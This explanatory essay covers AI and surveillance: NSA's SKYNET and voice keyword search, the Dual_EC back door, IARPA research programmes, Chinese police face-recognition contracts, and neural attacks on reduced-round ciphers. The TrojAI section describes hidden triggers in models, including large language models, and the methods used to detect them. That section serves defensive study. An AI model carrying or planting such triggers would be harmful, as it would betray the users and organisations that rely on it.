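In February 2016 Ars Technica published an article by Christian Grothoff and J. M. Porup arguing that SKYNET might have mislabelled thousands of innocent Pakistanis, which could have led to drone strikes. Their main expert was Patrick Ball, director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a non-profit that applies statistics to evidence of abuses. SC Magazine reports that Ball thought random forests were a good algorithm, so he was objecting to how NSA had trained and tested its model.

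Ball objected, fairly, that seven known couriers were too few to learn from. Half of seven is not a whole number, so the published rates depend on where the third or fourth courier fell in the ranking. If the software found four of the seven, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 90%.

When the team added the extra examples, the false positive rate improved, but the couriers' average ranking worsened from 1/9.9 to 1/14. The team calculated this ranking by averaging one divided by each courier's rank, so one courier in second place and six far down the list would produce about 1/14. The closing slide pairs the better false positive rate with a ranking of about 1/10, which is closer to the result from before the extra examples.

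Ball also criticized testing a model on the records it was trained on, which makes any model look better than it is. This criticism is unfair to NSA regarding the couriers, because its team left each one out of training in turn and tested the model on that courier. It may be right about the 100,000 random phones. If the same phones were used for both training and testing, the forest had already been trained to classify them as innocent, and the actual false positive rate was higher than reported.

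Boing Boing (2016) quotes a further objection, that the model will "totally overlook" terrorists who behave differently from those in the training data. For example, SKYNET would not detect a courier who left his phone at home. This objection does not depend on the details of the test.

The main reply is that a score only started an inquiry. ACLU's *SKYNET* (2015), a catalogue entry for the overview slides, lists three stages, the last of which is "analytic triage", in which analysts sort through the software's results. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* presents both Ball's criticism and the objections of Martin Robbins, who disputed the press accounts in a Guardian article. SKYNET could be useful for choosing whom to look at next even if 99% of its flags were wrong. It would narrow 55 million phones to 4,450, which 20 analysts could check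 in about a year if each checked one phone a day.

The slides partly support the reply. In them, the team called its results preliminary and did not connect any score with a strike. The claim that SKYNET had been running since 2007 is also doubtful. Ars Technica inferred it from the date 20070108 on one slide deck, but this is almost certainly the date of NSA's classification manual, since the same date appears at the foot of an unrelated 2011 memo about speech software.

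But human review helps only if reviewers are willing to disagree with the software. The highest-scoring phone that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The slide describes him as a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood, and notes his employer. SPYSCAPE's *SKYNET* reports that he "absolutely" denied belonging to either group. A reporter who covers militants has to travel to meet them, which would explain why his phone moved like a courier's. The software used only metadata, which could not show what groups he belonged to, so people must have supplied that label. The team included the result among its findings without treating it as a possible mistake.

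### Searching phone calls by word

NSA's speech software had reached far more of its staff than SKYNET had. The Intercept (2015) reported on the software in a series of articles based on Snowden's documents. In a staff newsletter article, *For Media Mining the Future Is Now*, Picone (2006) described the goal as "Google for Voice". An analyst typed a word such as "detonator", and the software found calls in which somebody had probably said it. It could search calls as they arrived or months of stored recordings. The first version, RHINEHART, appeared in 2004 and used commercial software from the start-up Nexidia.

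Its successor, VoiceRT, was due to start operating in Baghdad in September 2006, with a design capacity of one million recordings a day. According to a page from the leaked intelligence budget, published as The Intercept's *Black Budget* (2015), NSA aimed to make one million voice files searchable in 2008 but managed 255,000. It cut the target to 300,000 for the following year and missed that as well. The budget does not give the period that each count covers, so these figures may not be directly comparable with VoiceRT's daily design capacity. By 2012 the agency was replacing VoiceRT with a system called SPIRITFIRE.

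How accurate was any of this? The best answer comes from Britain. SIRDCC Speech Technology Working Group's *SIRDCC Speech Technology WG assessment of current STT technology* (2009) was a secret evaluation for the Security Service, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, also known as MI5. Staff from GCHQ and the Security Service compared three commercial systems on intercepted calls, mostly between speakers with Northern Irish accents. They used the standard measure:

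word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) ÷ words actually spoken

After some retuning, the best system had an error rate of 60%, the second 76% and the third 101%. The rate can exceed 100% because a system can add words that nobody said. The winner was Byblos, a system from the Boston company BBN that NSA had been running for at least ten years. As delivered in 2007, Byblos transcribed the end of a remark about expecting a call on Thursday morning as "the coma mission and mourn". After training on similar calls, it recovered "call maybe some" and "morning", but not "Thursday", the word an analyst would have wanted.

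GCHQ found the unaided transcripts worthless, but it got useful results when it tuned the software to expected content. In the first application, staff adjusted Byblos to detect strings of digits, and it reliably detected telephone numbers spoken by Caribbean drug smugglers, even though its general error rate was above 100%. Searching for a word also tolerates more errors than transcribing a whole call. If software has a 40% chance of detecting a word each time it is spoken, and the speakers use it five times, the chance of detecting it at least once is about 92%, assuming that the errors are independent.

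Accuracy depended heavily on training on transcripts of similar speech, and these cost about £1,500 per hour of recording. The British group expected error rates of 30% to 40% with hundreds of hours of transcribed speech. Public recordings were a poor substitute because they mostly contained Americans, often college students whom researchers had paid to chat.

NSA's software for searching voice recordings by keyword worked best in Spanish. NSA's *How Is Human Language Technology Progressing?* (2011) reports successful searches in Texas and Latin America, but difficulties with Pashto and Farsi, for which there was little training data. Noisy radio recordings added to the difficulties. NSA's *Finding Nuggets — Quickly — in a Heap of Voice Collection* (2011) credits the Spanish software with helping to find tunnels in Tijuana, and predicts that the Afghan systems would need many months to catch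 up. Its author was openly trying "to sell the technology" to sceptical linguists, so the admission about the Afghan systems is more credible than the success stories.

NSA's needs differed most from the market's in these hard languages. In NSA's *For Media Mining, the Future Is Now! (conclusion)* (2006), staff complained that companies would never find most of the languages they needed profitable. They were therefore developing software to recognize the basic sounds of speech in more than 90 languages, so that an analyst could search for a word by its sound without a full speech recognizer for that language. They also proposed in the article to rank intercepts by what each analyst had found interesting before, and cited Amazon's product recommendations as the model.

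The British evaluation describes the test programme run by DARPA, "with significant steer from NSA", as the main force behind improvements in speech recognition. It was written in secret for colleagues, so publicity was not a motive for exaggeration, but it also recommended the system that NSA used. Much of the government's influence therefore seems to have come through money and test standards, while companies and universities built the systems. NSA's own research on language technology was small compared with that role. NSA's *Human Language Technology Research* (2015), another part of the leaked budget, puts it at $34 million in 2012 and says it was partly meant to adapt results from DARPA and its intelligence counterpart, IARPA.

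The documents describe what the software could do in countries such as Iraq, Afghanistan and Mexico, but they don't show how often NSA used it on Americans' calls. Robert Litt, the intelligence community's chief lawyer, complained that The Intercept had ignored the difference between technical capability and legal authority. He then declined to acknowledge that the techniques existed, which made it hard to report on their legal limits.

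### BULLRUN and a generator with a back door

NSA could search only calls and messages that it could read, and BULLRUN, its secret programme against encryption, used more than mathematics to read them. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) connects the programme with a method of generating random numbers that three standards bodies had approved.

Encryption software makes its keys from random numbers, so anyone who can predict those numbers can work out the keys. Dual_EC, a random number generator, uses a secret number, s, and two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve (a curve whose points can be combined by a kind of addition). At each step it outputs most of the result of multiplying Q by s, and multiplies P by s to get the next secret number. The method is secure only if nobody knows how P and Q are related.

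But whoever chooses the points can pick a number d and set P = d × Q. Then

d × (s × Q) = s × P

so the published output, multiplied by d, reveals the next secret and everything that follows. The generator holds back 16 bits of each output, which means at most 65,536 guesses, a trivial number for a computer. Anyone without d faces a problem that experts believe to be infeasible.

Using the back door against real software was less straightforward. Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*, a website by cryptographers who studied the affair, explains that products from RSA, Microsoft and the OpenSSL project exposed different amounts of output, and some had bugs that interfered with the attack. The 2006 version of the standard also made the attack difficult whenever a program mixed in extra input. Project Bullrun's *Modification in SP800-90 in March 2007* describes a change the following year that removed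 this obstacle.

The case that NSA holds d, the secret number that would let it predict the output of the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG, is strong but circumstantial, because nobody has published d. The generator was slower than its rivals and its output was less random, which leaves few innocent reasons for promoting it. The attack needs one multiplication per guess and no machine learning.

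## What research grants and police contracts show about surveillance money and AI progress

Companies and universities built much of NSA's speech software, partly with government money. Public records of research grants and police contracts help show whether surveillance spending has benefited anyone besides the agencies. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the US intelligence community's research agency, pays outside teams to work on the agencies' problems and lets them publish many of their results. In China, economists have tracked what face-recognition companies did after winning police contracts.

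### Ten hours of phone calls

IARPA's Babel programme covered the kind of languages NSA staff had expected companies to neglect. According to *The Faetar Benchmark* (2024), the programme aimed to rapidly develop speech recognition and keyword search for languages with few transcribed recordings.

For each language, a team trained its software on a small set of recorded phone conversations and then had to find given words in other recordings. *Leveraging Twitter for Low-Resource Conversational Speech Language Modeling* (2015) used Babel's "limited language pack", which contains only ten hours of conversation. The Tamil pack had 70,258 words, 14,264 of them distinct, so each distinct word appeared about five times on average. Many probably appeared only once. If so, Turing's rule for unseen items implies that new calls would contain many words missing from the training data. The researchers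 turned to Twitter for more text.

The usual score for keyword search is the term weighted value, which penalizes both missed words and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. *End-to-End Open Vocabulary Keyword Search With Multilingual Neural Representations* (2023) explains that the standard version allows only one cut-off score for all search words. Software may score most matches for one word high and most matches for another low, so teams first have to put the scores on a common scale. The rule suits intelligence work because an analyst who types in a new word has no time to tune the software for it.

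Babel's recordings began becoming public in 2016. *Human Languages with Greater Information Density Increase Communication Speed* (2021), a linguistics study with no connection to intelligence, cites the recordings for Turkish (2016), Tamil and Zulu (2017) and Telugu (2018). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reused Babel data in speech recognition contests in 2020 and 2021. *Written Term Detection Improves Spoken Term Detection* (2024) still used five of the languages for training and testing, including Pashto, which NSA's own software had trouble with in 2011.

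*The Faetar Benchmark* traces speech benchmarks for languages with little data back to IARPA's Babel program. This is good evidence of Babel's influence, since its writers were presenting their own benchmark and had no obvious reason to flatter IARPA. But a shared benchmark mainly affects what researchers work on and how they compare results, and it is much harder to show that it improved any commercial product.

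### Searching Lithuanian in English

In a later programme, MATERIAL, IARPA wanted software that would let an analyst type a query in English and get back documents and recordings in a language the analyst did not know. *Beyond Ranked Lists* (2025), a paper on one team's system, describes three kinds of query. Most were for items containing a translation of a particular word or phrase, such as "campaign". Others were for a topic, so a search for "safari" should find big-game hunting in East Africa but not a cruise on the Nile. The third kind was for examples of something, so "virus" should find documents about HIV or influenza.

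MATERIAL's official score, as *Segmenting Subtitles for Correcting ASR Segmentation Errors* (2021) gives it, is the average over all queries of

1 − (share of relevant documents missed + β × share of irrelevant documents returned)

with β set to 40 in that paper's experiments. Suppose 10 documents in a collection of 10,000 are relevant, and a system finds eight of them but also returns 50 irrelevant ones. The two misses cost 0.2 and the 50 false alarms cost another 0.2, for a score of 0.6. A system that returns nothing scores 0, and so does one that finds every relevant document but also returns 2.5% of the irrelevant ones. The weighting makes sense for an agency with too few linguists, because each false alarm takes up some of their time.

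One team raised its search scores by changing where the software divided speech into sentences. Speech recognizers often put the breaks in the wrong places, which confuses the translation software, so the team trained a model on subtitles to place them better. *Subtitles to Segmentation* (2020) reports that the search score for Lithuanian news broadcasts rose by 0.125 with one translation system, even though the standard measure of translation quality for Lithuanian did not improve. Changes that do little for someone reading a translation can evidently still improve search. On Lithuanian conversations, however, two of the three translation systems scored zero. In this one team's experiments, the software did worst on conversation, which is the kind of speech that fills intercepted phone calls.

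*Cross-language Information Retrieval* (2021), a survey of the field, suggests using speech search to choose which recordings an expert speaker of the language should listen to, partly because machine translation was less accurate for speech than for text.

Companies were meanwhile supplying important parts of the technology. In *Cross-lingual Information Retrieval with BERT* (2020), researchers adapted BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and tested it by searching Lithuanian text and speech with 300 short English queries. IARPA's MATERIAL program had provided the task and the test collections.

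### Faces that older tests left out

Janus, IARPA's face-recognition programme, improved on existing tests by creating harder ones. *Unconstrained Face Verification using Deep CNN Features* (2015) points out that two widely used public collections contained only faces that an older detection program had found. They therefore left out many of the turned heads and badly lit faces that are common in surveillance footage. Janus included such faces, and its tests grew quickly. The figures below come from *Multicolumn Networks for Face Recognition* (2018).

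| Janus benchmark | People | Still images | Videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 5,712 | 2,085 |
| B | 1,845 | about 21,800, nearly half of them without faces | 7,011 |
| C | 3,531 | about 31,300 | 11,779 |

In the main test, the software decides whether two sets of pictures show the same person. *Unconstrained Still/Video-Based Face Verification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes the two main measures. The true accept rate is the share of same-person pairs that the software correctly matches, and the false accept rate is the share of different-person pairs that it wrongly matches.

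Early results on Benchmark A were modest. VGG Face, a well-known system, matched 80.5% of same-person pairs at a false accept rate of 1% but only 60.4% at 0.1%, according to *von Mises-Fisher Mixture Model-based Deep learning* (2017). Another method in the same comparison matched 88.6% and 72.5% at those rates. Even a false accept rate of 0.1% was loose for police work, since a search for one face among a million strangers would produce about 1,000 false matches.

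Benchmark C allowed much stricter tests. *Crystal Loss and Quality Pooling for Unconstrained Face Verification and Recognition* (2018) reports 19,557 same-person comparisons and more than 15.6 million different-person ones, which is enough to measure false accept rates down to one in ten million. At that rate, the software makes only one or two false matches in the whole test, so one odd pair of photographs can change the result a great deal.

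Researchers outside the programme could use IARPA's benchmarks, and anyone building a commercial or foreign surveillance system could learn from the published results. Here too, the programme depended partly on a company, because the University of Maryland had trained some of the networks in its Janus system on MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of celebrity photographs assembled by Microsoft.

### Checking other people's models

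TrojAI, a defensive programme that IARPA announced in 2019, was meant to find hidden triggers in finished AI models. An attacker can train a model to behave normally until its input contains a particular trigger, such as a small mark in a picture. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, gives the example of an intrusion detection system that ignores any traffic carrying the attacker's mark. IARPA focused on finished models because many organizations get their models from outside suppliers and cannot inspect the training data. This focus suggests that in 2019 the intelligence community already expected to use models it had not built.

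NIST kept a set of test models private, ran the teams' detectors on them and posted the scores on a public leaderboard. One of the teams' two main approaches was weight analysis, in which the detector looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters, the numbers fixed during training, without running the model. This is fast and works best on small models when there are reference models to compare with. In a large model, the few parameters that a trigger affects are hard to find among the rest.

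Trigger inversion takes more computing but was arguably the most successful approach. The detector searches for a small change, such as a patch in one corner, that makes the model give the same wrong answer for many pictures. A clean model usually needs a much larger change, so a small one is suspicious. But Reese and colleagues found that models can also pick up such weaknesses by accident. If nearly all the cows in the training pictures stand on grass, a model may come to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker can exploit that too. A detector may therefore find a real weakness without showing that anyone planted it.

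Detectors that worked on images often failed on language, and adapting them took the teams a lot of work. The teams could reduce the effect of a trigger they had found, but they could not be sure of removing it without damaging the model. Large language models were even harder, because a trigger of five words from a vocabulary of 50,000 allows about 3 × 10^23 combinations, and an attacker could also use an abstract idea or the course of a conversation instead of a fixed phrase. Reese and colleagues called these models a "security crisis" and said the older detection methods were obsolete for them.

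Reese managed the programme at IARPA, so these admissions are more credible than the report's claim that the programme turned AI trojans from an academic curiosity into a recognized national security concern. IARPA released datasets as well as the leaderboard, but its staff had hoped outside researchers would be more involved. TrojAI could not start work on large language models until Meta released its LLaMA models in February 2023.

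IARPA's grants are good evidence of what the agencies wanted, but not of what they went on to use. A team can meet every target and still produce software that no analyst uses, while an agency may have secretly adopted a method and improved it. In the published work, IARPA's clearest contribution to AI was a supply of difficult tests and data that few companies had reason to collect. Companies provided some of the most important models.

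### Police cameras and shop cameras

The Chinese evidence concerns products that companies released, so it is better suited to measuring commercial effects. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, collected nearly three million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and matched them to 7,837 face-recognition companies. They found 28,023 contracts between these companies and the police or other public security bodies. In one, a city police department in Heilongjiang Province ordered a system to store and analyse at least 30 million facial images.

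Chinese companies have to register new software and major upgrades with a government ministry, so the economists could count each company's products. They labelled 13,000 of them by hand and trained a neural network to sort the rest by intended customer. One product was a traffic monitoring system for cities, and another was a recognition system for shops.

Comparing companies that had police contracts with companies that had none would be misleading. The police may choose stronger companies, and a contract brings money and reputation as well as data. Beraja and his co-authors therefore compared companies whose first contracts all came from public security bodies but probably gave them different amounts of data. They called a contract data-rich if the local area had more high-resolution surveillance cameras per person than the median when the police awarded it. The calculation is

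effect of richer data = change in output after a data-rich contract − change in output after a data-poor contract

with adjustments for lasting differences between companies and for trends that affected all of them. Three years after the first contract, the results were as follows.

| Type of software | Extra products after a data-poor contract | Further products if the contract was data-rich | Further products as a share of output before the contract |
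|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | 5.8 | 1.9 | 20% |
| Government | 5.6 | 2.9 | 52% |

A data-rich contract was associated with about 7.7 extra commercial products. Richer data accounts for only a quarter of these, an estimated 1.9 products, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.8 to 2.9. The rest may reflect money, reputation, growth that would have happened anyway, or the data that even a data-poor contract provides.

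A company can reuse police data, or software trained on it, to develop commercial products. Street cameras record the same people from several angles and in different light, and software that has learned to match faces across those cameras can also follow a shopper through a store. But programmers cannot work on a police system and a retail one at the same time, so a police contract could have reduced a company's commercial output. The results suggest that the benefit of the data outweighed the loss of programmers' time.

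Beraja and colleagues took their results as a sign that the data had helped companies develop commercial AI directly, and not only by teaching them to manage large datasets. Companies did release more software for storing and transmitting data after data-rich contracts. But the estimated effect on commercial AI barely changed when the researchers accounted for how much of this software each company had made beforehand.

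Companies with data-rich contracts may have been stronger to begin with, since they had released an average of 27 products before the contract, against 21 for the others. But the economists reported that the two groups' output had followed similar trends until then. The result also held when they adjusted for local income and the size of the contract, left out Beijing and Shanghai, or excluded companies working for a government in their home province.

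Other weaknesses are harder to remove. The economists could not see which data a company received, so they inferred it from the number of cameras nearby. Their software identified the intended customer correctly only 72% of the time, although the study's findings were similar under stricter settings. The product count also ignores quality, so a trivial program for shops counts as much as a very good one. The economists also tried counting only major releases, but this only partly solves the problem.

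The economist Matilde Bombardini (2021), discussing *Data-Intensive Innovation and the State* at a conference, called it creative and important. She considered it and a companion paper the first to show that government purchases of AI have important spillovers into commercial AI. Her praise is informed, but her comments do not independently replicate the analysis.

### Protests and thunderstorms

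The companion paper, *AI-tocracy* by Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), examines whether the police buy face recognition in response to unrest, and whether those purchases also lead to new products. The economists used a database built from news reports, which listed 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China from 2014 to 2020. When unrest in an area rose by one standard deviation (a measure of spread, here about 18 events), police purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations, or roughly 0.7 of a contract, compared with an average of 1.7 per quarter.

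But a fast-growing city may have more protests and also buy more of everything. To show that unrest caused the purchases, the economists used the weather to find protests that happened for reasons unrelated to police budgets.

The economists started with 18 measurements from weather stations, including rain, thunder and visibility, and combined them with one another and with whether unrest was occurring elsewhere in China that day. Weather matters mostly on days with unrest elsewhere, because good weather doesn't produce a protest unless people were already planning one. A statistical method called LASSO then selected the combinations that best predicted local unrest. Thunder on days with unrest elsewhere was among the strongest predictors. The unrest that the weather predicted was followed by more police purchases, and the effect was 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations, larger than in the simple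 comparison.

This works only if the weather affects purchases through unrest alone. A storm could also reduce the police budget by damaging the local economy, for example. Adjusting for local income and government revenue did not change the result, and weather without the information about unrest elsewhere did not predict purchases. A more troubling problem is that the published figures come from one random division of the data. According to a footnote, the median estimate across 100 divisions was 0.24, much closer to the simple comparison. Unrest probably leads to more purchases, but the larger figures look too high.

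Beraja and colleagues then looked at companies whose first government contract came from the police in an area with recent unrest. Two years later, these companies had released about ten more products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. About five of the ten were commercial. This figure is larger than the 1.9 in the earlier study because it covers everything a contract brings, including the money, while the earlier one isolates the effect of richer data.

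The result is less certain when these companies are compared with others that won contracts in similarly troubled areas from government bodies such as hospitals and schools. The companies with police contracts released 5.5 more commercial products, but after adjusting for company size and contract value the difference fell to 2.0, which could be due to chance. The economists argued that this adjustment goes too far, since money is one of the ways a contract helps a company. When they used the weather to identify troubled areas, the adjusted difference was 1.6 and statistically significant. The effect is probably real, but its size depends heavily on the method.

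Police contracts in troubled areas also roughly tripled the likelihood that a company would start exporting, though exports were rare, with 176 deals among the 7,837 companies. The economists found no sign that companies without contracts lost out, which counts against the idea that the winners merely took business or staff from their neighbours.

They also find that the technology seems to work as the police intend. Where the police had bought one standard deviation more face recognition, weather that favours protest had about a quarter less effect on unrest. AI bought by other public bodies had no clear effect. The estimate for police purchases is only weakly significant in some versions of the analysis, and the police did not choose at random where to buy the technology. If the estimate is right, unrest leads the police to fund better surveillance software, which in turn makes later unrest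 less likely.

### From faces to language models

The two Chinese studies provide evidence about surveillance by police and public security bodies, but little about agencies that intercept communications. Their data end by 2020, before large language models became commercially important. Face-recognition companies needed many pictures of the same people, and the state had far more of these than anyone else. Developers train language models largely on text and computer code from public sources, so a police video archive is much less useful to them.

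Intercepted calls might help train speech software, especially for dialects with few public recordings. But an agency that passed them to a company would risk revealing whom it was listening to, and the company could hardly use software trained on them in a public product. IARPA avoided these problems in its Babel program by using recordings made for research. Anyone could use those recordings, though they amounted to far less data than the Chinese police could offer.

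The amount of commercial software produced is also a poor measure of whether the public gained. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman warned in *Data-intensive innovation and the State* (2021), an earlier version of their study, that a surveillance state's demand for AI may promote growth while distorting innovation, diverting resources and infringing on civil liberties. Police demand could give a country excellent facial recognition software but leave it with less of something its people would have preferred.

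The published version names satellite images and health records as other areas where the state holds much of the useful data. Both are better candidates for commercial spillovers than intercepted communications, because a government can share them without exposing how it gathers intelligence, though health records require safeguards for patients.

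## What experiments with neural networks show about attacking ciphers

Code-breakers can make their own training data, several million examples in a few seconds, unlike the face-recognition companies that relied on police archives. Since 2019 researchers have used such data to train neural networks to attack modern ciphers. Nearly all their targets are reduced-round ciphers, which are weakened for study by repeating the scrambling steps fewer times than the real version does.

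### Following a difference

Most of these experiments build on differential cryptanalysis, the attack that IBM and the NSA kept secret in the 1970s. The attacker chooses a difference between two messages and tracks how it changes as the cipher encrypts them.

Code-breakers measure the difference with an operation called XOR, written ⊕, which compares two strings of bits and gives a 1 wherever they disagree. If a cipher mixes in its key k by XOR, the key drops out of the difference:

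(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

Other steps, such as ordinary addition, change the difference in ways that depend on the data. Speck32/64, which relies on addition, is the smallest of a family of ciphers that NSA published in 2013 for small devices. It encrypts 32 bits at a time under a 64-bit key, in 22 rounds. Each round rotates the left half of the data by seven places, adds the right half, mixes in part of the key, and then combines the result with a rotated copy of the right half.

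Carrying disturbs the difference. The 4-bit numbers 0100 and 0101 differ only in the last bit. Adding 0010 to both gives 0110 and 0111, which still differ only in the last bit. Adding 0011 instead gives 0111 and 1000, which differ in every bit. Over all possible numbers, a difference in the last bit stays unchanged half the time. A difference in the leftmost bit always stays unchanged, because any carry out of that position is discarded. Gerault's *AI VS Cryptanalysts* shows that the usual starting difference for Speck is a single bit that the first rotation moves to the leftmost position.

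Extra rounds protect a cipher well because the probabilities of the individual steps multiply. Suppose a difference has a 1 in 4 chance of behaving as predicted at each of eight steps. The predicted difference then appears about once in 65,536 pairs, whereas random 32-bit outputs would show it once in 4.3 billion. After 16 such steps the two rates are the same, and the prediction is useless.

### An experiment on Speck

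In the talk *Using AI for Block Cipher Cryptanalysis*, Gohr (2019) described the experiment that started the current line of research. He worked for the BSI, Germany's federal information security office, and had presented the work at the CRYPTO conference that year. The security writer Bruce Schneier had argued that neural networks need something to learn and are unsuited to "the high-entropy, seemingly random world of cryptography".

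To make each training example, Gohr's program picked a random key and two messages, the first of them random. In half the examples, the second message was the first with the chosen bit flipped, and the program labeled the pair "real". In the other half, the second was an unrelated random message, and the program labeled the pair "random". The program encrypted both messages for a set number of rounds and gave the network the two outputs, 64 bits in all. Because the keys kept changing, the network could not memorize one and had to learn something about Speck itself.

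Training used ten million examples, with another million for checking progress and several fresh sets for the final test. The network had only about 100,000 adjustable numbers. It arranged the 64 bits as four rows of 16, detected patterns down and along the rows in up to ten stages, and gave a score between 0 and 1. Cryptographers call a test that separates a cipher's output from random data a distinguisher, and a neural distinguisher is a neural network trained to do this.

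For comparison, Gohr calculated how often each of the 4.3 billion possible output differences should occur, treating the rounds as independent. The resulting classical test labelled a pair "real" if its output difference was more common than expected by chance. Benamira, Gerault and colleagues reproduce the results in *A Deeper Look at Machine Learning-Based Cryptanalysis*.

| Rounds of Speck32/64 (out of 22) | Classical accuracy | Neural accuracy |
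|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91.1% | 92.9% |
| 6 | 75.8% | 78.8% |
| 7 | 59.1% | 61.6% |
| 8 | 51.2% | 51.4% |

Guessing would score 50%. The network beat the classical test at every number of rounds, although its lead at eight was only twice the stated margin of error. Up to seven rounds, a few minutes of training on a gaming graphics card was enough to do this. Ordinary training failed at eight rounds, so Gohr first taught the network an easier version of the problem and then used 100 times as many examples.

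### How a 51% guess becomes useful

If a group of pairs is either all real or all random, an attacker can have the network classify each pair and go with the majority. With 10,001 pairs and 51.4% accuracy, the network classifies 5,141 correctly on average, about 140 more than half. That number typically varies by about 50 either way, so the majority is unlikely to be wrong.

The table gives the chance that the majority is right, assuming the pairs are independent and the network is equally accurate on real and random pairs. The lowest accuracy comes from a 2025 experiment on 17 rounds of another cipher, Simeck.

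| Judgements combined | 61.6% accuracy | 51.4% accuracy | 50.4% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.6% | 51.4% | 50.4% |
| 101 | 99% | 61% | 53% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | 81% | 60% |
| 10,001 | over 99.9% | 99.7% | 79% |
| 100,001 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99.4% |

If the network's edge over guessing is halved, the attacker needs four times as many pairs for the same confidence. A weak distinguisher is therefore useful only while the attacker can keep collecting data from the target.

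In practice, networks recognise one kind of pair better than the other. At seven rounds, Gohr's network recognised 53.3% of real pairs and 69.9% of random ones, so an attacker should accept a group as real when somewhat fewer than half the judgements favour it. Counting votes also ignores the network's confidence in each judgement. A better method is to convert each score p to 10 × log₁₀(p ÷ (1 − p)) and add the results, which is Turing's weight of evidence again. A score of 0.9 adds about 9.5 decibans, and a score of 0.52 adds about 0.35.

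### Recovering a key

A distinguisher for seven rounds helps an attacker find the key when the cipher has more than seven. The attacker guesses the part of the key used in the last round, which is 16 bits in Speck32/64, and uses it to undo that round. If the guess is right, the data look like the output of a cipher with one round fewer, and the network gives them high scores. A wrong guess in effect scrambles the data further.

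Gohr tried this on nine rounds with 64 chosen pairs and ranked the possible last-round keys by score. The correct key came first in 35.8% of 1,000 trials, compared with 13% when he used the classical test.

Gohr then found a way to avoid trying every key. Unlike a full decryption, undoing a single round with a nearly correct key leaves some of the structure intact, so the score from a wrong guess hints at which bits are wrong. His program used these hints to choose its next guesses.

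To reach 11 rounds, he added two rounds at the start and used classical methods to find a difference between messages that would often pass through them. He also used "neutral bits", message bits that can be changed without affecting whether the difference passes through those two rounds, so each successful pair of messages supplied many others. The attack took 15 minutes on average on one thread of a desktop processor. It required computation equal to about 2^38 encryptions, against 2^46 for the best earlier attack, which would have taken more than two days at the same speed.

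This improved on published work, although the attack was on a version of Speck with half its rounds removed. It also depended on a good deal of human cryptanalysis, since Gohr chose the difference, designed the attack and extended it to more rounds by hand. The attacker needed to choose roughly 23,000 pairs of messages and have them encrypted, which an agency that is only listening can't usually do. Gohr listed learning from messages that the attacker knows but has not chosen as an open problem.

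### What the network had found

One test suggested that the network used more than the output difference. Gohr XORed both outputs with the same random value, which leaves their difference unchanged and makes the classical table useless. The network could still tell altered pairs from unaltered ones.

Benamira and colleagues worked out much of what the network was doing. It relied partly on likely differences one or two rounds before the end. They then wrote a test by hand that undid part of the last round and looked for those earlier differences. The test matched the network's accuracy for five, six and seven rounds and ran faster. Bao, Lu and colleagues later derived explicit rules from how bit values and differences interact in Speck's additions, and used them to improve the classical test.

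The pattern that Gohr's network detects in ciphertext seems fairly simple. In *A Quantization-Aware Training Based Lightweight Method for Neural Distinguishers*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced the network's finely graded weights with −1, 0 and 1. The simplified network needed 13.9% as many operations as the original and lost only 2.87% in accuracy on six rounds of the cipher.

The network had detected something that specialists missed, and the specialists could then do without the network. *Neural-Inspired Advances in Integral Cryptanalysis* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses a network similarly, as a "feature explorer", for a different type of attack on a cipher called SKINNY. Such results are a good reason to use neural networks to check new ciphers for weaknesses, but a weaker reason to expect them to break ciphers that have already withstood decades of scrutiny.

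### How many rounds later work has reached

Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues report in *Survey* that 238 works had cited Gohr's article by February 2025. Many applied his method to Simon, NSA's companion cipher to Speck, or to Simeck, which academics based on the two. The results below come mainly from *Enhancing Deep Learning-Based Rotational-XOR Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) and an earlier review, *SoK* (Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues). Some of the networks take several pairs as input at once, so the accuracies are not directly comparable.

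| Cipher | Total rounds | Neural distinguisher, one key | Neural distinguisher, related keys | Neural key recovery, one key | Neural key recovery, related keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speck32/64 | 22 | 8 (51.4%) | 10 (55.6%) | 13 | 14, for some keys only |
| Simon32/64 | 32 | 12 (52.3%) | 14 (52.4%) | 17 (9% success) | 15 (75% success) |
| Simeck32/64 | 32 | 12 (51.6%) | 17 (50.4%) | 17 (30% success) | 17 (40% success) |

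In a related-key attack, the attacker sees messages encrypted under two keys and knows how the keys are related, but not what they are. A well-designed system picks its keys at random, so they have no useful relation. The first Wi-Fi encryption standard was badly designed and did use related keys, each made by joining a changing public number to a fixed secret.

*Improved (Related-key) Differential-based Neural Distinguishers for SIMON and SIMECK Block Ciphers* (2022) introduced this setting to neural attacks on Simon and Simeck. Liu and colleagues used a variant in which the second message is a rotated copy of the first with a bit or two flipped, and the keys are related in a similar way. Much of the relation survives because Simon consists largely of operations that turn rotated inputs into rotated outputs. Only the constants added to each round's key break the symmetry. Liu and colleagues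 also found that leaving out the left half of Simon's output hardly affected accuracy and made room for more pairs.

Liu and colleagues' distinguishers set records for neural networks, but reached only one round further than the previous best on Simon and two on Simeck. The extra help was even less useful for key recovery. Earlier one-key attacks had broken two more rounds of Simon than theirs and the same number of Simeck, because they could use standard techniques to add rounds at the start. Liu and colleagues admit that their attacks look weak by comparison.

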